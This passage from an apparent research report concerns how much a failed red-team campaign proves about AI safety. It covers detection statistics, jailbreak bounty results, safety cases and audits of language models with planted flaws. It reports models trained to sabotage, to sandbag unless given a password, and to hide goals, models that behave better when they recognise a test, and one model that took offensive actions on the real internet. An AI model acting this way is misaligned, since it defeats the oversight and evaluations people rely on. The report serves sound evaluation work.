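odds of a flaw after a null result = odds before × (1 − detection rate)

How much a null result proves also depends on the odds of a serious flaw before the test. Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve defenses they attacked, so an evaluator might give a new defense of the same kind a 90% chance of having such a flaw, or odds of 9 to 1. A null result from the stronger team lowers those odds to 0.9 to 1, a 47% chance. A null result from the weaker team lowers the chance only to 88%.

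### The rule of three, and the attacks it covers

If a test consists of many separate tries, a null result also limits how often such tries can succeed. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the largest chance of success per try, *p*, at which *n* independent tries would still all fail at least 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

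Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the exact formula to the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. If a model gives no harmful reply to any of them, the upper limit on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57%. A model at that limit would still give harmful replies to about 57 of 10,000 similar requests. FAR.AI uses the same rule to calculate minimum costs for models on which it found no jailbreak.

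The limit covers only attacks from the same source as those in the test. Suppose a model always fails on one style of request. That style makes up 1 in 10,000 of the prompts a benchmark might contain, but nearly all of the prompts a determined attacker sends. A test with 520 prompts would find nothing 95% of the time, yet the attacker would almost always succeed. As Kaur points out, without some assumption that links the test prompts to real ones, a null result puts no limit on the rate of harm in real use.

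Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the real requests came from ordinary use, and a benchmark could differ greatly from those while closely matching what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check whether the benchmarks do.

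The tries also have to be independent. Benchmarks often contain families of prompts that paraphrase one idea, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

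*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a safety screen for AI-assisted genome design that refused none of 288 legitimate research requests. From this result, the paper puts the upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals at 1.03%, "conditional on independence."

### How much evidence a null result carries

Red teams sometimes report harm in systems whose risk is acceptable, perhaps because the judge made a mistake or the weakness was trivial. Kaur allows for this with two rates. The first, *q*₁, is the chance that one trial produces harm if the system's risk is too high. The second, *q*₀, is the same chance if the risk is acceptable. After *n* independent trials without harm, the evaluator multiplies the odds that the risk is too high by the likelihood ratio:

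[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

With one trial and *q*₀ = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio and dropping the minus sign. One bit halves the odds, and ten bits divide them by about 1,000.

The table gives four of Kaur's examples. The last column shows the probability of excessive risk after each null result, for an evaluator who started at 50%.

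| Test without a harmful result | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Bits | Chance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 | 44% |
| One campaign by attackers who rarely break acceptable systems | 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 10% |
| Five such campaigns | 90% | 10% | 15.85 | 0.002% |
| Five campaigns by attackers who break nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 2.92 | 12% |

One failed campaign by the more selective attackers provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts. Five failed campaigns by the attackers who break nearly everything provide slightly less than that one, although both groups succeed against 90% of risky systems. If attackers also succeeded against 90% of acceptable systems, their failure would provide no evidence, because it would be equally likely whether the system was risky or acceptable. An evaluator therefore needs to know a red team's success rate against acceptable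 systems as well as risky ones.

In these examples, a trial is a whole campaign. An expert who sends 100 prompts, shaping each one in response to the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. If the expert starts with a wrong idea about the model, all 100 prompts may fail for the same reason. Kaur counts a second trial only if the procedure starts again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favor by miscounting trials. Counting one campaign as five would make the remaining risk appear to fall from 10% to 0.002%.

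Even separate teams can miss the same flaws. Suppose the methods everyone uses always miss the same 10% of serious flaws, and any competent team finds the other 90%. Each team then has a detection rate of 90%, but five teams together still miss 10% of the flaws. If their failures were independent, they would miss only 0.001%.

### The claims ladder for rare harms

For a fixed benchmark, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the rates of harmful replies under the two hypotheses. Kaur compares each rate with a rate half as high, because a 50% reduction is the most common claim of improvement in safety reports. The resulting "claims ladder" gives the number of prompts each claim requires, with no harmful reply to any of them.

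| Claim | Higher rate is 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has an upper limit at 95% confidence | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the higher rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
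| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Testing for a harm that is ten times as rare takes about ten times as many prompts. The eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. The largest supports every claim in the table at a rate of 1%, but only the first two at 0.1%. Below that rate, it supports only an upper limit. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could feasibly run. Even with that many, a null result cannot halve the odds for harms that occur in fewer than about 1.4 of 100,000 replies, so a developer worried about such a harm needs other evidence.

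How far the odds have to fall depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, release makes sense only once the odds of excessive risk are below 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, a hundredfold fall takes 915 prompts if the rate in question is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

The ladder is based on only two fixed hypotheses, so its results are narrower than they sound. A tenfold shift toward safety at the 1% level means the rate is more likely to be 0.5% than 1%, and 0.5% might also be unacceptable. If the alternative were a model that never gives a harmful reply, about half as many prompts would produce the same shift.

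Kaur writes that at a 1% rate, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful reply, at 3.78 bits against 2.77. But both results favor the lower of the two hypothesized rates. A model with a 1% rate should give about five harmful replies in 520, and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three, so even one is fewer than expected. Kaur acknowledges this, but a reader who hears only that a clean run outweighs a failure could easily misunderstand the comparison. If the question is whether anyone can get a model to help with a weapon at all, one reproducible success is close to conclusive, while a null result on a benchmark provides almost no evidence.

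The inputs are also uncertain. Kaur chose the campaign rates to illustrate the formula and took the benchmark harm rates from sparse published estimates. To measure *q*₁, an evaluator needs a system known to have the flaw. Measuring *q*₀ is harder because it requires a system known to be acceptable. An upper limit on *q*₀ is enough for a cautious estimate, since too high a value makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

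Kaur proposes a reporting template for evaluators to fill in for each model and type of harm. It asks for:

- the threat model, the attack procedure and what counts as one trial
- the exact numbers of trials and harmful results, the number of replies per prompt and the correlation between related prompts
- the upper limit on the harm rate, with and without an adjustment for that correlation
- *q*₁ and the control system used to measure it, *q*₀, and the resulting likelihood ratio
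- the strongest claim on the ladder that the test supports
- how far the prompts differ from those in real use, and how well the model resists kinds of attack that were not in the test
- whether the harm may be too rare for a null result to rule out.

Developers already have most of this information, but few publish it. Across nine of their public documents, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and denominator. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The model answered each prompt five times, but the card omits how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers cannot work out the rate per reply.

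### Testing an attack on a model that it should break

A positive control is a system with a known weakness, which evaluators use to check that a red team can find weaknesses. FAR.AI's leaderboard test had something close to this, because the attacks that failed on two models worked on the other two, so the null results did not come from broken software. But the weaker models may have had more obvious flaws, and finding those does not show that the attacks would expose a subtle flaw in a stronger model.

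Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, made a control that closely resembles the defended system. They worked with image classifiers and altered each defended model so that a successful attack was sure to exist:

1. They took an image and made many slightly changed copies. Some were well within the limit on what an attacker may change, and others were exactly at the limit.
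2. They kept the defended model except for its final layer, and trained a new final layer to distinguish the two groups.
3. They checked that the new layer separated the groups perfectly. Every copy at the limit was then a successful attack, because the threat model permits the change and the model labels the copy differently from the original image.
4. They ran the original evaluation's attack on the altered model and recorded whether it succeeded. They also tried random changes, to see how easy the test was.

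Zimmermann and colleagues applied this check to the evaluations of thirteen published defenses. An attack passed if it succeeded on at least 95% of the images. Later attacks had already broken eleven of the defenses, and the researchers broke the other two. The original attacks failed the check for eleven of the thirteen.

One of these attacks succeeded on only 4% of the images, although a successful attack existed for every image. The researchers found an error in the evaluation's code. After they fixed the error and ran the attack for longer, the attack passed the check with a perfect score. The corrected attack reduced the real defense's accuracy from the published 60% to 1% or less.

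If a defense includes a detector, the attack has to pass two checks. First, it must fool the classifier without setting off the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector may rarely react on the altered task. The second check therefore requires the attack to find an image that does set off the detector. One published attack scored 26% and 63% on these checks. The researchers' replacement scored 99% and reduced the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

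The check missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators aimed it at the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The altered model makes no mistakes on unchanged images, so the check could not reveal this error. In the other, the check was too easy to pass, since random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

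Passing the check is therefore necessary but doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. Four of the later attacks failed the check but still broke the real defenses. Those breaks count, though stronger attacks probably exist.

Evaluators can adjust how hard the check is. If it is too easy, any attack passes, and if it is too hard, even a good attack may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting at the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If random changes then succeed nearly as often, passing the check is only weak evidence that the attack is good.

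### Planted flaws in language models

Researchers can train a flaw into a language model and ask people or an automated agent to find it. Recent tests of this kind have used hidden behaviors, such as sabotage, rather than jailbreaks, so their detection rates do not carry over directly to a jailbreak red team. The same design can still be used to test one. For example, a developer could send a red team several models, including an older version with a known universal jailbreak, without saying which one it is.

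Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a researcher who did not know which was which then had two hours to review the results. The researcher identified all five correctly.

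On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Sabotage by the other two appeared in individual transcripts, but other strange behavior obscured it in the overall summaries and average scores. An evaluator who read only the summaries and scores would have recorded two false null results.

Three successes out of three is also a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 29%. At that rate, a null result would lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 41%. The saboteurs were also easy to detect, because the researchers had not trained them to hide what they were doing.

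Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the search harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team trained two models to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three benign models, and could give any of the five models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours looking for the sandbaggers. It caught one of the two but also accused all three benign models. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

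Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. Even so, the result shows why evaluators have to measure false alarms, since a team that accuses every model has a perfect detection rate even though its accusations carry no information.

A more precise estimate requires many flawed models and a search that researchers can repeat. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated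 many varied prompts.

The rates varied by behavior. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs. In one group of models, it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. A tool that reads the model's internal activity raised that count to 8, and two of the prompting tools raised it to 15. A team's average detection rate can therefore be a poor guide to its chance of finding a particular flaw. A routine audit may find flaws less often than this agent did, because the agent knew that each model had a planted behavior and could make ten guesses. All 56 models were flawed, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms on sound ones.

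Earlier results were somewhat better. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, reports that an automated agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. The agent had trouble with subtle behaviors and ones that rarely appear, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*.

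Researchers can also plant an effect to test a statistical comparison. If a test finds no difference between an agent with a defense and one without it, the defense may be useless or the test may be too small. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) planted defense effects of known size to see which ones its tests could detect. For an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, one test had a 10% chance of detecting an effect of 1 percentage point and a 65% chance of detecting one of 3 points, and it detected 5-point effects every time. The paper also compared pairs of runs of the same undefended agent, where any significant difference would be a false alarm. It found significant differences in 3 of 52 pairs, close to what chance would produce.

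### When the control is too easy

A detection rate from planted flaws is useful only if natural flaws are about as hard to find. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the rate varied widely with how the models were trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time against models that learned the behavior from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time against models that learned the behavior from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. If an evaluator initially put the chance of a flaw at 50% and there were no false alarms, finding nothing would lower that chance to 33% at the higher detection rate and 44% at the lower one. Nobody knows which group better resembles a future model with a natural flaw.

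Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural flaw might be more diffuse. The saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained also misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. Some revealed their goal when the agent wrote the beginning of their reply, but this may not work on a model that became a saboteur in another way.

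But a planted flaw can also be harder to find than one that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason in writing about concealing their abilities, and monitors had no such reasoning to read. A model that develops the same habit by accident might reveal it in its written reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't correct a detection rate simply by lowering it. It is safer to plant several kinds of flaw and report both the lowest detection rate and the average.

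Controls for judges have the same problem. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) tested an AI judge of code reviews. The judge had scored perfectly on easy planted cases, but this had not shown that it could tell true claims from false ones, so the researchers made harder cases by slightly changing true claims to make them false. The judge caught all 12. By the rule of three, this still allows a miss rate of up to about 25%.

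Evaluators can also fit a method too closely to the model they developed it on. Anthropic warns that many of the scenarios it built to find failures contain details that suit the models it was working with, so a lower failure rate in another model may only mean that nobody found the right version of the scenario for that model.

### When the model recognizes the test

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Kaur explains that if the real target behaves better when it recognizes a test and the positive control does not, the detection rate measured on the control is too high for the real target.

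Suppose a red team finds a planted flaw 90% of the time, but a flawed target recognizes half of all campaigns as tests and behaves well in them. The real detection rate is then 45%. If the chance of a flaw was 50% before the campaign, a null result lowers it to 35%, rather than the 9% implied by a 90% detection rate. If the target recognizes every campaign, the detection rate is zero, and running more campaigns would not find the flaw.

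In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough to rule out hidden goals. It expected the model to recognize artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analyzed in depth how often this happened or how it affected the results. METR also knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. It still named the tests' sensitivity as its main disagreement after Anthropic revised its report.

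METR added that it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is also a null result, but it comes from real use, where the model had no test to recognize. Public use is weaker evidence about a model that waits for a rare opportunity. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate test recognition and red-team its own review processes, which would show how often those processes miss a problem.

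Evaluators can directly measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory and whether the models could distinguish such tests from real use.

Evaluators can also make their tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor system prompts, tool descriptions and code from real use. Their realism score, which is higher when audit transcripts are harder to tell from real ones, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating on tasks did not change significantly. Perhaps recognizing a test had little effect on whether the models cheated, or perhaps the new audits were still too easy to recognize.

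A model's statement that it believes it is in a test does not prove that it would act differently in a real situation. In September 2026, Anthropic described incidents in which its models took offensive actions on the real internet during cybersecurity exercises. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. An evaluator who dismissed the original behavior because the model thought it was in a test would have missed a real finding.

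## Stating a safety claim that matches the strength of its test

A public claim based on a null result, such as "Experts attacked the system for thousands of hours and nobody broke it", can be accurate and still lead readers to imagine much stronger attackers than the system faced. The best-documented example concerns Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters that screen what a user sends to a model and what the model writes back.

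### Thousands of hours against one defense

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes a public attempt to break a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Participants had to find one universal jailbreak that would get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

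A language model graded each answer by comparing it with what the tested model wrote without safeguards. An answer passed if it had at least half as much relevant detail. Testers knew the system's general design, and for most of the program they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five. Many of the best reports exploited the grading rather than the filters, for example with answers that scored points by being very long.

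One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and they did not count it against the classifiers. Leaving it out is fair in a claim about the classifiers but would be wrong in a claim about the whole system, because a real attacker could have used the error.

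The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version for chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the 183 testers had attacked the prototype, so their hours of testing provide little evidence about the practical version.

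### What a total number of hours leaves out

Anthropic's headline figure was "over 3,000" hours. The best estimate was 4,720, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers based this estimate on usage logs and testers' self-reported time, and they warn that this method may overstate the hours.

A total of 3,000 hours could mean one specialist working full time for almost a year and a half, or 183 people spending about two days each. This program was much closer to the second. Even the higher estimate averages only about 26 hours per active tester. If a particular jailbreak takes one person 100 hours to develop, testers who each stop after 26 hours will probably miss it, regardless of their combined hours.

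The payments also affected how hard people tried. They averaged about $20 per estimated hour, and many testers presumably earned nothing. Testers qualified for payment once the answers they got from the model had half the detail of the unprotected model's, so they had little reason to improve a jailbreak after that. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

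A public challenge followed in February 2025. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, the challenge involved over 3,700 hours of human red teaming and produced one fully successful attack. The Institute later developed an automated attack that also succeeded against the classifiers, even though the only feedback it used was whether the system had blocked each input. The human red teaming had not shown how well the defense would work against a new method.

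### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) continued the testing on four systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" if, for more than five of eight questions, an attack got answers at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's.

| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
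| One filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 |
| Cheap filter followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

Testers got answers to all eight questions with four of the 13 attacks on the earlier design, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of those four. They found one such attack on the single filter, after 100 hours. They found none on the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours, and that version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

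Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production version was the most robust. That may be true, but one finding is very little data. If the production version were as weak as the two-stage system, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 findings on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. At the earlier design's rate, the chance of one or none would still be about 12%. The campaigns also differed in payments, questions and the help testers received.

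Expert red-teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants had not found one that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. A robustness claim based only on the bounty would therefore have held for its participants but not for those experts.

### How recent claims compare

The next table lists the details that accompany six published results. A dash means the detail does not appear beside the result, though it may appear elsewhere in the developer's documents.

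| Result | Attackers | Effort | Access or knowledge | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025: no universal jailbreak | 183 active bounty participants | about 4,720 hours | ordinary access, general design | yes |
| Production version, 2026: one high-risk vulnerability | bounty participants | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | ordinary access, sample questions and grading rubrics | yes |
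| Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 0.41% attack success in coding | — | 200 attempts per scenario | — | yes |
| GPT-5.6, 2026: universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | UK AI Security Institute | hours, in some cases | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026: refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests | — | — | — | — |
| Two systems, 2024–2025: 40-fold rise in time to jailbreak | UK AI Security Institute experts | minutes, rising to hours | — | — |

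The Fable 5 figure for prompt injection comes from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing, as summarized by Digital Applied (2026). The rate for the older Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Readers need to know what the 0.41% counts. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model did extremely well. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, and every scenario is equally hard, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

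Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic has published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with five levels, from informational to critical. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. If the card uses the same scale, its claim does not rule out jailbreaks at the next level down, "high."

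OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. It bases this claim on offline tests, internal and external jailbreak testing, new automated attacks and a check that old jailbreaks no longer work. OpenAI reports that refusals on its own set of cyber jailbreaks rose from 59% for Sol to 91.5% for Astra. Using the same set for both models makes the comparison fairer, but the result covers only that set. If OpenAI trained Astra on similar jailbreaks, the improvement against unfamiliar ones could be smaller.

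Different red teams got different results against GPT-5.6. Forkast reports that OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks automatically. Yet according to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card states that the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI then tried 1,500 static attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. These results are compatible because the attackers and the versions of the safeguards differed.

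The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The 40-fold rise it reported applies only to biological misuse and to two models released six months apart. The UK government announced this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, without mentioning biology in that passage. Robustness varies across domains, providers and kinds of access. Davies, who presented the Institute's results, attributes the gains to developers' targeted investment rather than to more capable models. The 40-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to the robustness of other models or to other types of harm.

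### From red-team effort to risk

Even a precise claim about how much effort an attack takes doesn't establish whether that effort would stop anyone. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a case could use red-team results to estimate how many attackers the safeguards would deter.

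Each red-teamer tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many they obtain against the time they spend evading safeguards. The developer then combines these curves and asks how many real attackers would persist that long.

Suppose 100 novices a year try to cause some large-scale harm. With an unprotected assistant, an attempt takes four months of work, and 40 of them would persist that long. Red-team results suggest that evading the safeguards would add five months. Only 10 would persist for nine months, so the safeguards deter 30 people a year. If 5% of those who finish succeed, the expected number of successes falls from 2 a year to 0.5.

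Some harm would occur without the assistant. If the same work takes a year without it, and 4 people persist, the expected number of successes is 0.2. The assistant therefore adds 1.8 successes a year without safeguards and 0.3 with them. The developer multiplies the added successes by the damage per success and compares the result with the risk it has decided to accept.

The full model replaces the fixed four months with a curve, *p*(*t*), for the chance of success after *t* months of work with an unprotected assistant. If the requests made in that time take *E* months to get past the safeguards, the protected curve satisfies

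*p*_protected(*t* + *E*) = *p*(*t*)

The attacker makes the same progress but reaches each point *E* months later. The yearly risk is the average of the protected curve over the lengths of time people would persist, multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage per success.

The result also depends on how many people would persist and for how long. Clymer and colleagues take these figures from surveys of experts, and the figures may be badly wrong. If 20 people rather than 10 would persist for nine months, the assistant adds 0.8 successes a year instead of 0.3, even with the safeguards. An error in the measured effort of evasion can matter as much. If evasion really takes one month and 35 people would persist for five months, the assistant adds 1.55 successes a year, so the safeguards have achieved very little.

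Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, and say that some are false but that developers can make all of them conservative:

- A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Safeguards slow people down but do not change which requests they make, or in what order.
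- Novices want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

Independence is the most fragile assumption. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, *E* drops to almost zero for everybody, and in the example the added risk returns to 1.8 successes a year. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teaming to continue after release, and testers to be free to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. They also want the developer to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing that risk is about to exceed the limit. In their simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards collapsed because attempts were slow, but a month would be far too long to respond to a harm that takes a few days.

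The safety case also requires red-teamers who are on average more competent than the attackers they represent. Those attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with proven skill, pay them for success and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. During the main test, the developer would leave accounts open when it would normally ban them, and add the time it would take to get around each ban. The estimate does not cover experts or well-funded groups, so the developer needs separate evidence that the assistant would not help them much.

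In a simpler conversion, which they call illustrative, Sharma and colleagues took their best red-teamer's result to mean a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. If partial answers were useless and the steps were independent, someone would get through ten steps only 0.6% of the time. But a universal jailbreak would make the steps succeed together, so the calculation is reassuring only if nobody has one.

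### Giving the red team extra advantages

Real attackers may spend far more time than a developer can pay a red team to spend. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes compensating for this by making the red team's job easier. The company might tell its testers exactly how the safeguards work, or loosen the filters' thresholds so that more attacks get through. The paper also recommends separating the testers from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots.

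OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute similar advantages for testing OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards. OpenAI says these included unreleased prototypes, models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. They also included the option of switching off some protections, so the Institute could test one layer without first defeating the rest.

If a team with these advantages fails, the result is stronger evidence than the same failure without them, but nobody knows how much stronger. Full knowledge of a filter might save an attacker 10 hours or 1,000, and loosening a threshold doesn't save a fixed number of days. An evaluator could get a rough idea by having comparable teams attack the system at several thresholds and recording how the time to a first success changes. Extending that trend to the real threshold would still be a guess. Shah and colleagues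 say that relating the difficulty of access to overall risk needs more research.

Giving testers advantages can also make a successful attack hard to interpret. A jailbreak that works only with a filter switched off shows a weakness in the remaining layers, but does not refute a claim about the complete system. The published result should therefore include a list of the testers' advantages.

### Guarantees that cover a whole class of attackers

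A mathematical guarantee covers every attack in a defined class, including ones nobody has thought of, so within that class the claim doesn't depend on the attacker's strength. Randomized smoothing is the best-known method. For images, the system adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the majority result. A text filter can do something similar by blanking out words at random.

Suppose the filter receives copies of a request in which each word is kept with a probability of 10% and blanked otherwise, and it flags 95% of the copies of a harmful request. If an attacker replaces *k* words, all of them are blank in 0.9^*k* of the copies, and those copies are unchanged. The share of copies the filter flags can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9^*k*. With five replaced words, that is 41 percentage points, so the filter still flags at least 54% and the majority verdict stands. With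 six, the guaranteed share is 48%, which is too low to guarantee a majority.

A filter can seldom recognize a harmful request from a tenth of its words. If it is given half of them, one replaced word appears in half the copies. The guaranteed share falls from 95% to 45%, so the guarantee does not cover even one replaced word. This trade-off helps explain why the guarantee Chen and colleagues calculated for a randomized filter covered changes to only about two tokens.

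The guarantee does not cover attackers who rewrite the whole request, spread it over several messages or, in this version, insert extra words. It also does not cover harmful requests that the filter failed to flag in their original form.

CaMeL, the agent design that Nasr and colleagues left out of their attacks, offers a guarantee about actions. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A separate model, which cannot use tools, extracts values such as a date or an address from emails and web pages. Ordinary software then runs the program and checks each action against rules about where its data came from.

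Text in an email cannot change the agent's plan, but it can supply a false date or a misleading summary, and the agent may act on it if the rules allow. The protection also doesn't cover malicious users, because the user's request determines the plan. "Immune to prompt injection" would therefore be an overstatement. An accurate claim would be that untrusted text cannot make the agent take an action outside its plan, provided that the software and the rules are correct.

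### From a raw result to a worded claim

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot called Larch 2, which is supposed to refuse help with cyberattacks. The developer hires 12 people who have found jailbreaks in other commercial models. Each works alone for 40 hours through an ordinary account, which the developer promises not to close. They know the general design of Larch 2's filter, and each may spend up to $2,000 on other AI tools.

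The developer defines a universal jailbreak as a method that gets useful answers to at least 30 of 40 test requests. The testers don't find one; their best method works on 9 requests, and all their methods together work on 14. People check every reply that the automated judge marks as useful, and a random sample of the others.

As a positive control, each tester also spends 40 hours on an older version with a known universal jailbreak. The developer doesn't tell the testers which version is which, and half of them start with the older one. Nine of the 12 find a universal jailbreak in the older version. This shows that the testers are competent, although the old weakness may have been easier to find than any that remains.

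If the developer announced only that Larch 2 withstood 480 hours of expert attack, readers would not learn that those hours came from 12 independent campaigns of 40 hours each. With no success in 12 campaigns, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or 22%. As many as 22% of similar attackers could therefore still find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours. If ten of them tried at that rate, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded.

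A claim that matches the test would read:

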